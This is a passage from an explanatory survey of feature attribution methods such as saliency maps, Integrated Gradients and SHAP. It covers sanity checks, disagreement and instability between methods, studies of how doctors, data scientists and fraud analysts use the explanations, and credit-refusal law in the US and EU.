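*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test of whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned, without removing any features. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so an explanation that helps with debugging should change when the weights do. For the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. For a deep network, the analyst replaces trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer until no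 trained weights remain or in a single layer while the others stay trained, and compares each new saliency map with the original. A second test retrains the network on shuffled labels, which should also change the map.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, guided backpropagation and the related method Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on the model's weights or training data, although both methods had done well on other measures. A developer could have seen a convincing picture of a dog even if the network had not learned to recognize dogs.

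IG passes the test when maps are compared by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test on an image network. IG's correlation with its original map fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised and stayed there as more layers were randomised. DeepLIFT was also sensitive to the weights. The change may be less obvious by eye. With a black baseline, IG gives dark pixels little attribution, so even a random network's map tends to trace the bright parts of the photograph, and a viewer can mistake that outline for something the network has learned.

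Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a method that drew fresh random noise every time would produce maps with a correlation near zero and pass. Failing may not be decisive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data and the task. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore put two objects in each picture, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps for a random network looked different, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

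### Systems with known answers

If a network correctly names the digit in a picture with two objects, it must be using the digit, which gives a rough answer to check explanations against. A system with known equations can give exact numbers. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection in which small changes to three variables can grow into very different outcomes. They trained a network to forecast the three variables a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999).

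Higgs and colleagues used the equations to calculate how strongly each variable affects each later value. They built three sets of reference answers by putting these true slopes into the formulas for plain gradients, gradient times input, and IG. Exact Shapley values have no reference of their own, but they belong with IG because both explain the difference from a baseline that the analyst chooses.

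Both kinds of attribution matched their own references well. The signs agreed in 90 to 100 percent of cases, and the correlation between sizes was between 0.86 and 0.99, apart from one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). When each kind was compared with the other's reference, the signs still agreed in 65 to 76 percent of cases, but the correlation between sizes fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. An analyst who checked IG against the reference for gradient times input would wrongly conclude that IG had failed, because that reference measures a different quantity.

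The references describe the physics rather than the network, though, so a mismatch could mean that the method is wrong or that the network has learned something other than the physics. Higgs and colleagues found that the attributions were often furthest from the references in the calm parts of the system, where the forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network with the wrong slopes can still forecast well, and a faithful explanation of it ought to differ from the physics. The study, which has been submitted to a journal, is also small, with one network and three variables.

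A much larger simulation has the same limitation. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino generated tables of 50,000 rows and 50 features, with an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version, while in the other the median absolute correlation between pairs of features was about 0.20, with a few features more strongly correlated, which Cickovic and Serafino consider typical of credit and economic data. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on each version, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that measure importance for a whole model. They then compared the rankings with the order of the true weights and repeated everything 500 times.

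The median rank agreement for the top ten features was close to 1 when the features were independent. With correlated features, it usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. For comparison, moving the most important of ten features to last place and leaving the others in order gives an agreement of 0.45. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest true weights dropped out of the top ten.

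This is a strong warning to anyone who uses a single ranking to find out what drives defaults. But the test compares rankings with the process that generated the data, not with the fitted models. If the boosted trees relied on the wrong one of two correlated features, a faithful attribution would rank that feature highly and score worse as a result. This is clearest for the linear regression, whose marginal SHAP values come directly from its coefficients. For features with the same spread, exact values can give the wrong order only if the regression has estimated the weights wrongly. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods struggle to identify what drives a model's behaviour, which is more than their test shows.

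Their practical advice holds in either case. They suggest grouping correlated features into categories that people can interpret, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one attribution per group. They admit that with many features, defining sensible groups can become a research project in itself.

### Disagreement between methods

With no known correct explanation to check against, an analyst might run several methods and hope that they agree. The methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, even with the same model, input and data. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022.

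Higgs and colleagues calculated the correlation between the explanations of each pair of methods for the Lorenz network. The correlation was close to zero (−0.08 to 0.02) between plain gradients and the group that contains gradient times input and LRP. It rose to as much as 0.35 when they ignored the signs and compared only the sizes. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a variable raised or lowered the forecast, which is hard for a user who sees both explanations to miss.

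Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong, because they may measure different things. Plain gradients and gradient times input, for example, have opposite signs whenever the variable is negative. Disagreement does reveal an error when both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity. If Kernel SHAP differs from an exact calculation on the same value function, the Kernel SHAP estimate is off. Agreement is only weak evidence that methods are right, because methods that share a baseline also share any omissions it causes.

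### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Retraining can also change the attributions from a single method, because equally accurate models may rely differently on two features that carry nearly the same information. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how this happens in boosted trees. An early tree splits on one of the two features and removes much of the error that the other could have explained. Later trees fit the remaining error, so the first feature keeps its advantage. With another random seed, the other feature may come first. Adding trees to a single model doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's tests, one large model with as many trees as a collection of smaller ones had the least reproducible attributions.

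*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint by independent researchers, argues that no ranking of such features can have three properties at once. A faithful ranking agrees with the attributions of the model it explains. A stable ranking is the same for every model. A complete ranking puts one feature of each pair above the other, with no ties (this has nothing to do with shares adding up to the prediction). The proof takes four steps:

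1. Take two equally accurate models, A and B, where A relies more on income and B relies more on savings.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income.
3. A stable ranking must then put income first for B as well.
4. But a faithful ranking for B must put savings first, which is a contradiction.

The argument is correct but nearly true by definition, since one ranking can't match two models that disagree. To measure how often retrained models disagree, the researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10 percent of the models ranked the pair in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable.

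A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, so the figure is a poor measure of how serious the problem is. A dataset with a hundred features may have hundreds of correlated pairs, and it would count even if only two unimportant features swapped 80th and 81st place. Among datasets with at least 20 features, 93 percent were unstable. Some unstable pairs are near the top of the ranking. In a well-known set of breast cancer records, two measures of tumour size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and each ranked above the other about half the time. Correlation alone doesn't make the order unstable. In a set of real loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much and their order never changed.

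The theorem and the survey both concern global rankings, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. An applicant who wants to know why a particular model refused her doesn't need an explanation that fits other models, but she may have reason to complain if the explanation depends on a random seed. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated income features, the researchers trained 25 models and identified the main reason for each refusal. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, that reason depended on the model. The most common change was between salary and bonus, which an applicant might not consider very different reasons.

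A remedy called DASH trains many models independently and averages their absolute SHAP values, so that features that matter equally come out roughly tied. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 48 percent to below 1 percent. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* reports that a fuller version of the method raised the stability of rankings from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on house-price data, where rankings were already stable.

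The preprint's results for perimeter and area are less impressive. The order of these two features still reversed 45 percent of the time with averages over 10 models and 30 percent with averages over 25. It never reversed with averages over 50, but the researchers trained only 50 models, so those averages may all have used the same models.

Averaging also changes what the ranking describes. The bank has two formulas that fit its records equally well. One gives the missed payment a marginal share of 17.5 and the debt 24.5, while the other gives them 10 and 32. The averages, 13.75 and 28.25, are more stable than either pair but match neither formula. They suit a researcher studying what models trained on such data tend to use, but a borrower needs the shares from the model the bank ran.

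The preprint reports no peer review. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the impossibility argument, but it can't check the experiments or whether the definitions are the right ones. Retraining changes attributions by accident, but developers can also deliberately build models whose attributions hide what drives their predictions. To address the accidental changes, the preprint recommends that lenders stop ranking features against each other when retraining would change their order. For example, if income and debt-to-income ratio keep swapping ranks across a bank's models, the bank could report the two as "interchangeable key risk drivers".

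## Whether attributions help the people who use them

Tests of faithfulness and stability don't measure whether an attribution helps the person who reads it. A developer may want to use it to find a fault, a doctor to judge a patient's risk, and a rejected loan applicant to understand the decision. To show that attributions help, a study has to measure how well people do such a task with them and compare the results with those of people who see only the model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 toy studies did neither, since they tested only whether people divide credit the way the Shapley value does.

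### Developers looking for faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Six had a generalized additive model with plots of its curves, and five had boosted trees with SHAP plots. The two models were about equally accurate. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions designed to reveal them.

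One of the faults was a leak, meaning that a feature revealed the outcome in the training data but wouldn't for new cases. For 10 percent of the people who earned more than $50,000, the researchers replaced the person's age with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. As a result, the plots showed a spike in predicted income at exactly 38. Four of the eleven participants noticed that something was wrong. One of the others, who was using the additive model, didn't know why 38 mattered so much but said that it "makes sense". Another concluded "All's good!" after running a statistical test that agreed with SHAP.

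| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Model trained on 1994 data and proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

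Kaur and her coauthors used a lenient standard for these counts, accepting any mention of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Every participant had plots, so the study can't show whether the tools helped or hindered them. It does show that trained readers can explain away a fault that is plainly visible in a plot. The students in the husky experiment did better with LIME, but their classifier's flaw was easier to spot.

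Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same two tools. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing as the others to deploy it and about as confident in the explanations. Roughly two thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment.

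SHAP users read their plots less accurately than users of the additive model did, and they reported more mental effort. Across both tools, only 5.6 percent of respondents could accurately explain the score on a plot of a single prediction, although all of them had access to a tutorial. More than half didn't understand the plot at all, and these respondents often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes. Respondents with more machine learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model.

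Attributions have helped experts find real faults, as in the chemistry network described earlier. Those researchers went on to inspect the network's design, whereas Kaur's participants mostly did not investigate beyond the plot.

### Anaesthesiologists and low blood oxygen

*Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the best-known medical uses of feature attribution. The system, Prescience, predicts hypoxaemia, a low level of oxygen in the blood that can harm the brain and heart. It uses boosted trees trained on records from two hospitals, and shows doctors the main features behind each prediction.

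In one example, the odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are 2.4 times the normal odds. The patient's high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4, and the remaining factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75. The product of the four numbers is 2.4. (Shares of log-odds add up, so the matching effects on the odds multiply.)

The 2017 preprint *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* reports a test with five practising anaesthesiologists. They watched replays of operations and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each doctor had help from Prescience in about half of the cases, and no doctor judged the same case both with and without it. The table gives the AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores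 1.

| | Before surgery | During surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Doctors with the prediction and its explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Prescience clearly improved the doctors' estimates, but the test had no group that saw the predicted risk without the explanation. A doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the prediction would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, so the prediction alone could account for the whole gain. Lundberg and colleagues point out that the doctors did worse than the model, and that when they moved away from the predicted risk, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The doctors might have done better than the model if the explanations had helped them recognise its mistakes.

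The explanations may still have persuaded doctors to use a prediction they would otherwise have ignored. In a University of Washington news story, Su-In Lee, one of the researchers, recalls anaesthesiologists saying, "We are not really satisfied with just a prediction." A group that saw predictions without explanations would have shown whether this dissatisfaction affects how well anaesthesiologists judge risk.

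In the preprint, Lundberg and his coauthors estimate that with Prescience, American doctors could anticipate 30 percent of hypoxaemic events instead of 15 percent, or 2.4 million more events a year. They assumed the 15 percent and extrapolated the rest from five doctors watching recordings. They also suggest that many of these events may be preventable, because 20 percent of the risk prediction is based on drugs and settings the anaesthesiologist controls. This treats a share of a prediction as a causal effect. A low breath volume may be a sign of failing lungs, in which case changing the ventilator's settings might not help. The researchers do call for trials during live operations.

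### Heatmaps for eye disease

A trial of Integrated Gradients came closer to separating the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Ophthalmologists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy with help from a model. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review, reports that showing a heatmap with the model's prediction made grading more accurate than grading by "an unassisted expert or with the model predictions alone". "Model predictions alone" could mean either the model working by itself or doctors who saw its predictions without heatmaps. Only a comparison with those doctors would show that the heatmaps themselves helped.

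The same review reports that assistance made doctors less accurate on patients who did not have the disease. This may be because attributions have to satisfy completeness, so the heatmap highlights some spots even on a healthy retina, and a doctor looking for lesions may mistake them for signs of disease.

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a later screening system that applies a lesson from the trial. According to the paper, heatmaps can make graders more confident and accurate but also slower, so the system shows them only when it predicts disease. It groups the highlighted pixels into clusters and circles each one. Hiding heatmaps in other cases avoids false spots on photographs that the model considers healthy, but graders can still see misleading circles when the model wrongly predicts disease, which is when those circles would do the most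 harm.

### Approval, acceptance and correct decisions

Many medical studies of SHAP ask doctors whether they like it. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats, and 9 said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. The survey asked for opinions about prepared reports, so it doesn't show whether the reports would improve the cardiologists' diagnoses.

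People can also approve of attributions without understanding them well. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP plots and praised their bars and colours, but one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation cleared up confusion about labels and units, but many participants also liked the plots because they matched what clinicians already believed. A model that had learned an error common among clinicians would also produce plots that matched their beliefs.

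*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the need for hospitalization. The ten clinicians who took part generally rated SHAP the easiest to understand and act on. On average, they followed the model's advice 86 percent of the time. The researchers saw a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong.

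The clinicians' acceptance of 86 percent of the model's advice doesn't by itself show that they relied on it too much. Suppose a system gives yes/no advice on 100 patients and is wrong about 14. One doctor rejects exactly those 14 recommendations and gets every patient right. Another rejects 14 correct recommendations and follows all the wrong ones, so she is right about only 72 patients. Both accept 86 percent of the advice. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to compare how often people follow wrong advice with and without explanations.

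Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others that varied the number of features in a model and whether people could see its workings. Neither affected how willing people were to follow the model in general, but seeing too much of its workings could make them follow it when it was wrong, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. The models were directly readable, so no attribution method caused this effect.

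Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to predictions and explanations, write in *npj Digital Medicine* that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions "remains poorly understood". The studies above support this view. They provide good evidence that doctors like SHAP and that an accurate prediction can improve their judgement, but very little evidence that the attribution adds any benefit beyond the prediction.

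### Fraud analysts and technical scores

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison missing from the Prescience study. In its experiment, 37 people reviewed cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health, and decided whether each case was a risk. For some cases, they saw only the model's score. For others, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with short written reasons. The researchers, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested eight ways of filling in absent features and collected 3,735 reviews.

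The next table compares the eight versions using odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the same result as with no explanation for accuracy and confidence, but for clarity it means the average over all the explanations. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise a 50 percent chance to about 61 percent.

| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
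| With averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| From random cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From random cases, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From cases with a chosen range of predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

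No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The most favorable estimate, 1.19, has a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit or a small harm remains possible. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, and 25 had used explanations based on Shapley values before.

Participants' confidence increased, most clearly for averages, similar cases and altered cases. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues consider this a serious risk of automation bias, since people became surer of their decisions without getting more of them right. The researchers don't report whether explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was far from the truth. Over-reliance would produce this pattern, but such cases may also be hard for people to judge unaided.

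The rise in confidence looks worse because the two versions that raised it most also had the least accurate of the eight estimates. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values and checked the estimates against long Kernel SHAP calculations. The estimate and the full calculation agreed on the top feature only 63 percent of the time for the conditional version and 53 percent for the version with altered cases.

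The study also tested whether technical quality scores predict what people think of an explanation. Filling in zeros did best on a deletion test, but people found it the least clear. The version based on a chosen range of predictions did best on three other scores, including how strongly it concentrated the shares on a few features. People often found it confusing too. Across individual cases, no technical score was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and more concentrated explanations were associated with lower confidence.

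This is good evidence against using such scores to predict how clear an explanation will seem. It doesn't show whether they predict better decisions, because the researchers didn't test the scores against accuracy, and accuracy hardly changed, so there was little to predict. The chart also showed only the four largest shares, so people couldn't see much of what the scores measured. A deletion test can still be useful for checking whether an attribution matches the model.

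### Turning shares into reasons for refusal

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, either in the refusal notice or on request. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must state the principal reasons and cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders generally list no more than four reasons.

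A lender can produce such a list from attributions by taking the features that raised the applicant's predicted risk the most and looking up a standard phrase for each, such as "balances too high compared to credit limits". The software in Oliveira e Silva's experiment worked similarly, with phrases like "Age value of 70 is high". Calling a value "high" implies a comparison, so the lender has to decide which people to compare the applicant with.

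The official interpretation of Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. In feature attribution, these two averages would be called baselines. The lender may also use another method that gives similar results.

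The choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first on the list. Suppose again that the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 25 percent. None of the past borrowers who would pass has a missed payment or high debt. Compared with them, the loan applicant's missed payment accounts for 35 points and her debt for 25, so the missed payment comes first on her notice. If she is compared with all past borrowers instead, the debt comes first, because it accounts for 24.5 points and the missed payment for 17.5.

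The comparison with successful applicants seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, which is how she differs from people who got a loan. The 2026 experiment included a similar version, which drew on cases whose predictions fell in a chosen range. People found it confusing, but they were judging risk for someone else and might have reacted differently to being refused themselves.

Under the official interpretation, the reasons must also relate only to factors the system actually scored. A lender that relies on conditional SHAP values could break this rule by naming a factor the model doesn't use, so marginal or single-baseline values are safer.

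The format of an explanation may matter as much as the method behind it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension and Trust in Healthcare* (2024) tested explanations of medical predictions on medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted occlusion, a simple method that removes features one at a time, more than SHAP. But when the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was between occlusion explained in text and SHAP shown as a chart, so participants may have just preferred text. Like the surveys of doctors, the study measured how well people felt they understood. A test for refused borrowers would have to measure whether they can spot an error in their file or tell what would change the decision.

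### What European law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The European Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate, and she wanted to know how the assessment had reached that result.

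The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but the court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

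The ruling doesn't require SHAP or any other method. It suggests that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The loan applicant's shares of 35 and 25 points don't show this. The bank could instead query its model, as described earlier, and tell her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, but that removing only the debt would not have changed the decision.
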